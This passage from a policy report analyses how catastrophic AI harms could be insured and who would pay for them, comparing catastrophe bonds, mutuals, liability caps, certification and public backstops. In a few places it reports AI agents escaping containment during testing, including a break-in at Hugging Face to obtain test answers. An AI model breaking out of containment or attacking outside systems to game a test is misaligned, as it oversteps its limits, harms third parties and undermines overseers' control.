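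Even a small chance of a shared fault is enough to cause the problem. If only a tenth of the expected losses came from a shared fault and the rest were independent, the chance of the fault would be 0.1% a year, but the insurer would still need about $10 billion if it happened. An insurer without the money would itself be judgment-proof, and its policies would be worth little when all its customers claimed.

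Kalinich described this fear in November 2025, when he said insurers could not afford a developer's mistake that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". Real losses would probably be less closely linked than in the example. A fault in medical answers does not hurt a shoe shop, some businesses check the model's output, and a developer can correct a model that it runs on its own computers.

Insurers have survived faults that affected many customers at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Estimates of insured losses ranged from $400 million to $1.5 billion, and according to Trout, early reports found no large rise in cyber premiums. This is partly because cyber policies limit or exclude many catastrophes. A faulty AI model could do damage for longer, because people notice a crashed computer at once but may not notice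 plausible wrong answers for months.

The developer's insurer faces the same danger in a single policy, because people hurt through all 10,000 businesses might sue the developer.

### The case that the fears are exaggerated

In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the American law professors Abraham and Sharkey predict that worries about insuring AI liability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They argue that existing policies already cover much of this liability without mentioning AI, and insurers have begun to sell small amounts of explicit AI cover. Cyber insurance began in the same way and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States alone. They also want courts to consider AI harms one category at a time. An insurer may be able to cover injuries from a faulty medical device that contains AI, even if nobody can yet insure against copyright claims.

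The new exclusions weaken the argument from silent cover, but they fit the comparison with cyber insurance quite well, since insurers first removed cover for hacking from their general policies and then sold it separately. CSIS accepts the comparison but objects mainly that the cyber market took about 20 years to mature, while businesses are adopting AI much faster. Cyber insurance also grew without improving security much.

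The $16.6 billion is spread over many businesses, and most cyber policies have low limits or exclude catastrophes, so even a large market can offer very little cover to any one company. Abraham and Sharkey's forecast is therefore more convincing for a hospital that uses AI, or a start-up that sells it, than for a developer that might owe $20 billion.

### Known and unknown risks

Insurers' ability to price a catastrophe that has never happened is a separate question from their willingness to do so. Trout looked at four kinds of catastrophe and concluded that insurers do fairly well with risks they know about, even when very unsure of the odds, but badly with risks they hadn't thought of.

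Nuclear power is his best example of a known risk. A 1981 study worked backwards from insurers' premiums and found that they assumed one serious reactor accident in about 400 years of operation. A 1975 government study had estimated one in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual events found the insurers' figure closer to the truth, which is impressive given how little data they had. But part of any premium pays for uncertainty, so the insurers' real estimate of the risk may have been lower. They also had a monopoly, so they could overestimate the danger without losing customers.

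Life insurers had planned for epidemics and came through Covid-19 fairly well. Insurers that cover businesses for lost income had not expected long lockdowns. Some thought their policies excluded pandemics, but courts ruled that they did not. Insurers were also unprepared for the attacks of September 2001. Afterwards, the price of each dollar of cover for Chicago's O'Hare airport rose more than 275-fold.

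By this standard AI catastrophes are at least partly known, since researchers have written at length about AI-assisted cyberattacks, bioweapons and loss of control. But insurers may need more than a general warning. Those that lost money on lockdowns knew about pandemics but did not foresee how governments would respond. Similarly, an insurer that knows agents can escape may not foresee that they will attack a company in search of the answers to their test. It is also easier to separate known from unknown risks afterwards, when anyone can label a badly priced risk as unknown. In the nuclear and cyber cases, limits on the policies also protected insurers from their worst errors.

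### Prices and amounts on offer

In or before 2025, insurers gave Trout a rough idea of what they might sell to frontier developers if the law required cover for catastrophes. A few might offer up to several hundred million dollars of cover, at a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the limit. He expects that nobody would sell much more than $500 million. The events of July 2026 may have changed these figures.

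| Cover | Yearly premium as a share of the limit |
|---|---|
| Typical cyber policy | 0.05% to 0.5% |
| Nuclear liability, site with one reactor | About 0.2% |
| Typical professional liability policy for a technology company | 0.3% to 3% |
| AI catastrophes | 6% to 10% |

At those rates, $500 million of cover would cost $30 million to $50 million a year, roughly 30 to 45 times what a nuclear operator pays for the same amount. A company that raises tens of billions from investors can easily pay that, so the shortage of cover comes from the insurers' side.

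Insurers can provide more than $500 million of cover for risks they understand. Some airlines and nuclear operators have policies in the low billions, and Trout estimates that a company could assemble at most about $20 billion by combining policies. That would pay for only a fifth of the $100 billion accident. He suggests that developers could cover more of the loss by insuring one another through a mutual.

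### Catastrophe bonds

Investors have much more money than insurers, and insurers already use catastrophe bonds to raise some of it to cover hurricanes and earthquakes. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Weil and Reti, AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes similar bonds for AI. A developer would set up a separate company to sell the bonds and keep the proceeds in safe assets, and the developer would pay investors interest every year. If a defined AI catastrophe happened before the bonds matured, some or all of the money would go towards the damage and the investors would lose that amount. Otherwise, they would get their money back. Because the money would already be set aside, compensation would not depend on an insurer staying solvent.

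The proposal assumes that investors would lose 2% of their money in an average year. They would want 10% to 14% a year in return, which covers that 2% and adds four to six times as much for accepting a risk they can hardly judge. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million would support bonds worth about $350 million to $500 million. At first, the bonds would therefore give all five developers together no more cover than insurers might sell to one of them, and at a higher price. Weil and Reti think the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years if regulators made cover compulsory and investors gained confidence.

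Someone also has to decide in advance what counts as a catastrophe.

| What triggers the payment | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A court awards damages | Matches what the developer owes | Victims may wait for years |
| A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources | Fast | May miss a disaster, or pay when little harm was done |
| Total AI losses across the industry pass a set amount | No dispute over whose model was to blame | Other developers share the cost of one developer's carelessness |

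The second trigger would fail, for example, if an agent wiped a hospital's records without taking over any computers. The proposal suggests combining triggers, so that a measurable event locks up the money and a court's finding of liability releases it. That would protect the money during the case, but victims would still have to wait for the court.

AI Frontiers proposes limiting moral hazard with a safety index, compiled from independent audits, that would raise the interest rate for riskier developers. The index would need the same information that insurers now struggle to get, and developers would have to publish much of it before anyone would invest.

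The interest rate could also give the public a rough estimate of the danger from people with money at stake. A 12% rate could reflect an expected loss of 2% a year plus a reward to investors of five times that, or an expected loss of 4% plus a reward of twice that. An AI disaster would probably also push down the price of technology shares, so investors who own them would ask for a higher rate or would have to pay to bet against those shares. Weil and Reti argue that if nobody bought the bonds, the risk might be higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors might equally be avoiding a second loss when their shares were already falling. The difference between two developers' rates would be easier to interpret than a single rate, provided both bonds had the same trigger, because general nervousness about AI would affect both.

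## Proposals for AI insurance mandates and caps, compared with the precedents

Left to themselves, insurers would probably sell a frontier AI developer at most about $500 million of catastrophe cover. Lawyers, insurers and campaigners have proposed laws to decide who pays for losses above that. They disagree about whether developers should have to buy insurance, whether their liability should be capped, and whether passing an outside inspection should protect them in court.

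### Trout's mandate and the AI mutual

In his 2024 paper, Trout proposed strict liability for what he calls a Critical AI Occurrence, an event that causes catastrophic losses or easily could have. Only the developer would be liable, so victims could not sue its customers or suppliers, and its liability would be capped. He argues that raising the cap much above $200 billion would make developers do less without making them more careful.

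The running example suggests otherwise for the largest accidents. If an accident would do $1 trillion of harm, a company able to pay for all of it would spend $530 million on care, and the chance of an accident would be 0.01%. With a $200 billion cap, the company would spend $369 million and the chance would be five times as high. But hardly any developer could pay $200 billion, so most would run out of money before reaching the cap.

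Trout's 2025 article describes the insurance in more detail. Only the few developers at the frontier would have to buy it, and only for named catastrophes, but they would need at least $2 billion of cover. The policy would have to cover the failure of critical infrastructure and harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which ordinary policies exclude. Developers could not use captive insurers to meet the requirement. Trout contrasts this with a mandate for perhaps $100 million of cover, applying to many companies and all kinds of harm. Under that mandate, the largest developers would use their captives, and everyone else would buy policies that excluded catastrophes wherever the law allowed it.

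Since nobody now sells $2 billion of such cover, the mandate alone could stop frontier development, which Trout does not want. He would have the government encourage developers to form a mutual, and threaten to create a joint underwriting association, a pool that regulators can force insurers to join, if they did not. A mutual would be cheaper because it returns its surplus to members, and it could borrow engineers from them. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), Trout, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani add that a mutual would enforce standards, review members' incidents and pay for shared safety research. They point out that most lawsuits end in settlements drafted by lawyers, with no expert investigation of what went wrong. All three work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC).

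The oil industry's experience gives some reason to hope that insurance would be available under an AI mandate. When the usual insurers refused to guarantee tankers in 1994, new companies took their place before deliveries stopped.

Schwarcz and Wolff mainly object that insurers won't be able to tell careful developers from careless ones. Trout replies that an insurer can demand particular safeguards even if it can't price them, and that a crude premium based on the size of the business still discourages companies from doing too much of something dangerous. This is a reasonable answer for products on sale, but it works less well for the internal test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, because a premium that rises with revenue doesn't make such a test more expensive.

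A mutual with five members would also be close to a captive, since each developer would own about a fifth of it. Trout warns that if courts judge developers by the industry's usual practice, a sole insurer can save money by keeping that practice lax. Strict liability removes this incentive, so his plan depends on the legislature adopting it along with the insurance.

### Weil's case for insurers over hired auditors

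Several current bills rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private auditors that a government licenses to check AI developers. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, objects that developers would choose and pay their own auditors. Companies that issued mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis shopped around for generous credit ratings in the same way.

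Weil proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance and leaving inspections to insurers, which lose money if they misjudge the risk. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay claims, without having to decide which models were safe. Developers would get no immunity. Each policy would cover the whole company for a year, and a large change would prompt a new assessment, for example if the company began a new frontier training run or released a model's weights.

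Supporters of IVOs often point to Underwriters Laboratories, a private body that certifies the safety of electrical goods. Weil replies that it earned its authority while accountable to fire insurers, who backed it from 1894 because they had to pay when buildings burned. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, as developers would pay an IVO. Weil thinks this arrangement still works for electrical goods because the people they could injure are mostly their buyers, whereas much of the danger from frontier AI falls on third parties. Weil's preferred model is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, because the insurers that fund its car ratings also pay for the crashes. But the institute was slow to rate how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians, who are also third parties.

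The plan is weakest for the largest disasters. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and no insurer could pay for an AI catastrophe on that scale. Weil accepts that premiums would therefore barely reflect such risks. To address them, the plan would require insurers to publish their risk assessments and hold them accountable for false ones. Developers might also share the cost of one another's catastrophes, the government might pay part of the loss, and courts could award punitive damages for near misses.

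Weil also argues that the precautions that prevent ordinary claims mostly prevent catastrophes too. That is plausible for containment, which failed in the Hugging Face case. It is less convincing for safeguards that stop an AI from helping someone make a pathogen, because an insurer might go decades without a claim that tests them. Weil's own formula for punitive damages allows for this problem.

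### Strict liability without insurance

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published a model bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*. It would make frontier developers strictly liable when an AI model causes at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption to critical infrastructure. The bill covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Every frontier developer in the chain behind the model would be liable for the whole loss, and they would then divide it among themselves. Businesses that only use the model would be exempt.

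A developer that published a model's weights would be liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes, including those caused by modified copies. Contracts that make customers cover a developer's liability would be void. The institute's summary includes no liability cap or insurance requirement.

The bill would help victims who cannot find out what happened at the developer, because they would not have to prove carelessness or a defect. But it would do nothing about developers that cannot pay damages, so it would hardly deter a small open-weight developer.

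It could even reduce care at some developers, since the $50 billion company in the running example takes more care under a negligence rule than under strict liability. This matters only if courts can work out the right standard and victims can prove the company fell short of it, and the bill's supporters doubt that victims can prove this. Compulsory insurance with an accurate premium would remove the problem.

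Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, raises a different objection in The ALI Adviser's *Insurability and Liability for AI Caused Harms*. He argues that expanding liability makes compensation through the developer's insurance considerably more expensive, although the usual argument for strict liability assumes it is cheap. The high legal costs of the asbestos cases support his objection. The institute could reply that its bill applies only to catastrophes, after which a victim's own insurance may not be enough.

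### Certification in return for legal protection

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes letting developers volunteer for yearly audits by a government-licensed private body. While certified, a developer could not be sued for harm that other people caused by misusing its models. It would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

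Ball argues that AI will be a platform that almost every activity runs on, like electricity or the telephone. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company. If developers had to pay for everything people did with machine intelligence, they would pay for a large share of ordinary crime and error. The comparison is incomplete, though, because a developer can train its model to refuse requests and watch for suspicious use. Ball also notes that many of the protected industries are among the most heavily regulated in the country.

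The protection would not have helped OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in, because Ball's proposal would leave developers fully liable for their own use of their models. Ball's example is a model that escapes from a test and harms outsiders.

Three states have considered versions of this bargain, which differ a good deal in how much protection they offer.

- **California.** SB 813 would have shielded developers from tort claims if they met the standards of an accredited private body. Weil reports that it failed in the 2026 session.
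- **Ohio.** House Bill 628 would have courts presume that a verified developer was not liable for the kind of harm the audit covered. A victim could overcome this only with clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct, or of deceiving the auditor or hiding a serious risk. The bill was still in committee in early August, according to CSIS.
- **Connecticut.** A law signed in June lets the state license up to five IVOs from July 2027. Certification is voluntary and counts as evidence in court, but it does not make the developer immune.

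In response to Weil's comparison with credit ratings, CSIS points out that the state would license IVOs and that the Ohio and Connecticut measures bar IVO staff from owning shares in the companies they check. Its claim that nobody supervised the rating agencies is exaggerated, because Congress gave the Securities and Exchange Commission power to register and inspect them in 2006, shortly before the financial crisis. Weil argues that a government able to catch lenient auditors would need the expertise it is supposed to lack.

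Ball proposes a stronger deterrent: if the government revoked a lax auditor's licence, every developer the auditor had certified would lose its protection. Developers would therefore have reason to avoid auditors known for leniency. But officials might hesitate to impose a penalty that exposed several large companies to lawsuits at once.

Legal protection may also undermine insurance. Weil and Arnold told California's policy working group that insurance probably won't make companies pay for the harm they do unless they are liable for it. An insurer pays only what its customer owes, so if certification removes that liability, the insurer has nothing to pay and no reason to inspect the customer. The SAFETY Act requires sellers of products such as bomb detectors to carry insurance for victims, but Ball's proposal has no insurance requirement.

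### A public backstop in layers

CSIS wants Congress to prepare a government backstop for AI catastrophes, modelled on Price-Anderson. Private insurance would pay roughly the first $500 million, then an industry-funded pool would pay up to the low tens of billions, and federal money would come last. CSIS takes these figures from Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, an AIUC-led report by 37 people.

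CSIS proposes building an incident database first, because Congress needs data on losses to set the layers sensibly. It also wants the law to define in advance what counts as an AI catastrophe and which official decides. The drug company Merck and its insurers fought for years over whether a war exclusion applied to about $1.4 billion of losses from a 2017 cyberattack. They settled in January 2024, the day before New Jersey's highest court was due to hear the case.

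CSIS says the backstop would cost nothing if it never had to pay, but the promise alone can make companies less careful, just as nuclear operators benefit from their liability cap even in years without an accident. To limit this moral hazard, CSIS proposes that the industry's money cover losses before the government's does. How well that works depends on how much of the industry pool the careless developer has to pay.

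*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) compares six ways to cover AI losses. It finds that a government backstop could pay for the largest losses but has the weakest political prospects, because there has not yet been an AI disaster to prompt legislation. Congress created the terrorism backstop after an attack, but it passed Price-Anderson before any serious accident at an American power reactor.

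Many of the people making these proposals would benefit from them. Fathom, a nonprofit, developed the IVO model, employed Ball as a fellow when he wrote his paper, and paid for the CSIS study that recommends IVOs. The coalition report's authors include staff of AIUC, the broker Aon and the insurer QBE, along with one researcher each from OpenAI and Anthropic. Weil is another author. (Being listed does not mean that an author agrees with everything in the report, or that an employer does.)

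AIUC's report warns that a disaster with $100 billion of direct damage could cost the American economy several trillion dollars if insurers and investors then abandoned AI. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* calls this a scenario, not a forecast. Some people in the industry consider AIUC's warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell insurance, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. The report's estimate that poor insurance could cost the United States $200 billion of output over a decade is especially weak, because AIUC got it by changing one input to an International Monetary Fund forecast without having the Fund's full model.

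The report also advises insurers to exclude losses that businesses suffer when a supplier's AI model fails. That would protect insurers when a single fault affects 10,000 customers at once, but those customers would then have to recover their losses from the developer.

### Direct regulation and incident reports

In *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue that regulators should now require reports of AI harms, along with audits and tests, rather than wait for insurers. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand cyber insurance, hoping that insurers would collect data on attacks and reward good security. Ten years later, Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report attacks directly to the government.

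Trout replies that a government agency will find the risks just as hard to judge, because most of the expertise is inside the industry. Schwarcz and Wolff concede that regulators will make mistakes but think regulators will learn sooner if they start early. Their plan alone would not compensate anyone. A regulator can also work alongside insurers, as the nuclear regulator does, so the two approaches are compatible.

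Schwarcz and Wolff, the coalition report and CSIS all want the government to collect data on AI incidents. Illinois passed a law in July that requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

### Who would pay for a $100 billion accident

| Proposal | Liability rule | Cap | Required cover | Public layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trout | Strict and exclusive, for catastrophes | Around $200 billion | $2 billion or more, no captives | For losses nobody can insure |
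| Weil | Ordinary liability, plus punitive damages for near misses | None | An amount set by the government | Possible for the largest losses |
| Future of Life Institute | Strict, for catastrophes | None | None | None |
| Ball | No liability for others' misuse while certified | Complete protection for those claims | None | None |
| Ohio bill | Presumption against liability for verified risks | None | None | None |
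| Connecticut law | Ordinary liability, with certification as evidence | None | None | None |
| CSIS | Modelled on nuclear law | Nuclear law has one | About $500 million, then an industry pool | Federal money above the pool |
| Schwarcz and Wolff | Ordinary liability, plus direct regulation | None | None | None |

Suppose a developer causes $100 billion of damage but can pay only $20 billion, and the industry pool holds another $20 billion. All amounts below are in billions of dollars.

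| Design | Insurers | Industry pool | Developer's other money | Left for victims or the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, no required cover | 0 | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| Trout's mandate at $2 billion | 2 | 0 | 20 | 78 |
| Layers, with liability ending at the top of the pool | 0.5 | 20 | 0 | 79.5 |
| Layers, with the developer liable above the pool | 0.5 | 20 | 16 | 63.5 |
| Ball's bargain, after misuse by a customer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

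In the fourth row, the developer has already paid $4 billion into the pool as one of five equal members. With the same required cover, Weil's plan would give the same result as Trout's unless rivals also had to contribute. If four rivals split the remaining $78 billion equally, each would owe $19.5 billion. Alphabet could pay that out of about two months' profit, but many smaller developers could not pay it.

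Strict liability alone leaves almost as much unpaid as the capped layers, unless the developer is rich. If Alphabet caused the $100 billion accident, strict liability could make it pay all of it. Under the capped layers, Alphabet would owe only its $4 billion share of the pool, and the public would be $79.5 billion short.

The cap would also weaken developers' incentive to prevent accidents. In the running example, a company that stands to lose less than $5 billion spends nothing on prevention, so a $4 billion share would not change its behavior. Real developers would have other reasons to be careful, since they would also lose customers and investors. Congress could still strengthen the incentive by making the developer at fault pay a larger share of the pool, or by leaving it liable for damage above the pool.

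### What a $2 billion policy changes

A $2 billion policy covers only 2% of the same accident. A company with $100 billion that bought the policy at a flat premium would still stand to lose $98 billion, so its spending on care would fall only from $300 million to $298 million. The $20 billion company would lose everything in the accident with or without the policy, and would still spend about $139 million on care.

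If the insurer prices accurately, so that the premium always equals its expected loss, the $20 billion company spends $148 million on care, and the chance of an accident falls slightly, from 0.5% to 0.45%.

Insurers have talked of charging much more than that, up to 10% of the limit. For a $2 billion limit, that is $200 million a year, or 20 times the expected loss when the chance of an accident is 0.5%. If the insurer lowered that price in proportion to the risk, the company would spend $248 million on care and the chance of an accident would fall to 0.17%. A high price can greatly reduce the risk, but only if the insurer inspects closely enough to know when to lower it. A flat premium of $200 million for every developer would have no effect on care.

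The insurer could also refuse to cover a developer that did not meet its conditions. Because the developer could not legally operate without insurance, losing coverage could cost it far more than the $2 billion. But preventing the accident altogether would save the insurer only about $10 million a year in expected claims. Unless the law or its customers demanded more, the insurer would have little financial reason to spend more than that on inspections, even though the total expected harm is $500 million a year.

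### Where AI differs from nuclear power

The nuclear comparison works best for accidents during a developer's own training and testing, because a few known companies run the models on computers they control, much as a utility runs its reactor. The Hugging Face break-in was one such accident.

Once customers use the model, the developer is more like the company that built the reactor. Nuclear law makes the operator liable and protects its suppliers. Trout's proposal for exclusive liability would instead make the developer pay for a catastrophe and protect the business that decided what the model was allowed to do. He cites research finding that users can prevent less of the harm as models become more autonomous. But a company can still decide whether to connect an agent to a power grid, and it has less reason to be cautious if the developer will owe all the damages.

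Open-weight models are harder to cover with a nuclear-style pool because, unlike a reactor, they can be copied and run in another country by anyone. After an attack, victims may not know which model was involved, or its developer may be a foreign company that never joined the pool. The members would then have to pay for harm caused by an outsider's model or leave the victims uncompensated.

Congress would also have to decide who belongs in the pool. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses every reactor, so it is clear which 95 reactors take part. For AI, the Future of Life Institute uses a threshold based on the amount of computation used in training. Ball warns that such thresholds go out of date, and that several failed to cover the first reasoning models, which gained much of their ability from extra training at the end. He would regulate companies instead of individual models.

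Inspectors from the utilities' own institute had influence partly because the federal regulator could shut a plant down. No federal agency licenses AI training in the same way, though the Trump administration used export controls in 2026 to restrict two of Anthropic's models. The utilities could also be frank with one another because they mostly did not compete. AI developers compete for the same customers, so a developer might worry that if it told a mutual's inspectors about a weakness in its model, engineers on loan from a rival would hear about it.

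The cost would be split among five developers instead of 95 reactors, so each developer's $4 billion share would be about 25 times what an operator owes for a reactor. Utilities can keep selling electricity after an accident elsewhere, but AI developers depend much more on investors, who might stop funding all five after a disaster at one, just when the developers had to pay into the pool. Congress could reduce the risk of nonpayment by collecting some of the money in advance.

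AI also changes much faster than nuclear reactors do. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone doubles about every four months. A reactor can do roughly the same damage in its last year as in its first, so a cap that rises with inflation stays in proportion to the danger. An AI cap indexed the same way might be far too low within a few years, and Congress has often left caps unchanged for decades.

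### Where the politics stand

No federal law requires AI developers to carry insurance against catastrophes. The Trump administration has favoured what CSIS calls a light-touch approach to AI, and CSIS finds that the federal government has taken no position on whether AI insurance should grow or shrink. Victims have to rely on existing law.

California has moved away from liability. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have made some developers liable for harm from their models. The safety law he signed a year later focuses on disclosure and caps financial penalties at $1 million, as Schwarcz and Wolff noted in October 2025.

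Most of the liability proposals in Congress would make it easier to sue but include no other source of compensation if a developer cannot pay.

- **The AI LEAD Act.** Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it in September 2025. It would let people sue developers over careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises and unreasonably dangerous products, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.
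- **Hacking by AI agents.** Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make developers and operators liable for it under both civil and criminal law, as Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported on 1 October.
- **The CLAIM Act.** Representative Lori Trahan's draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. On the same day in October, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate plan for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

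Trahan also sponsors the FRONTIER Act with the Republican Jay Obernolte. The bill would require large developers to undergo independent audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Weil wants Congress to amend it so that insurers do the checking. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September, but none had reached the floor.

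OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers most involved in the debate, have disagreed about liability. In April 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI supported an Illinois bill to protect developers from liability for catastrophes, as long as they had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. Anthropic opposed the bill. Its thresholds for a catastrophe included 100 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion of property damage, close to those at which the Future of Life Institute would impose strict liability. The frontier AI law that Illinois passed in July requires outside audits but attaches no legal consequence to their results, according to CSIS.

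Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January. They are preparing AI bills on independent testing, consumer protection and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). President Trump can veto any of the bills, and overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in each chamber.
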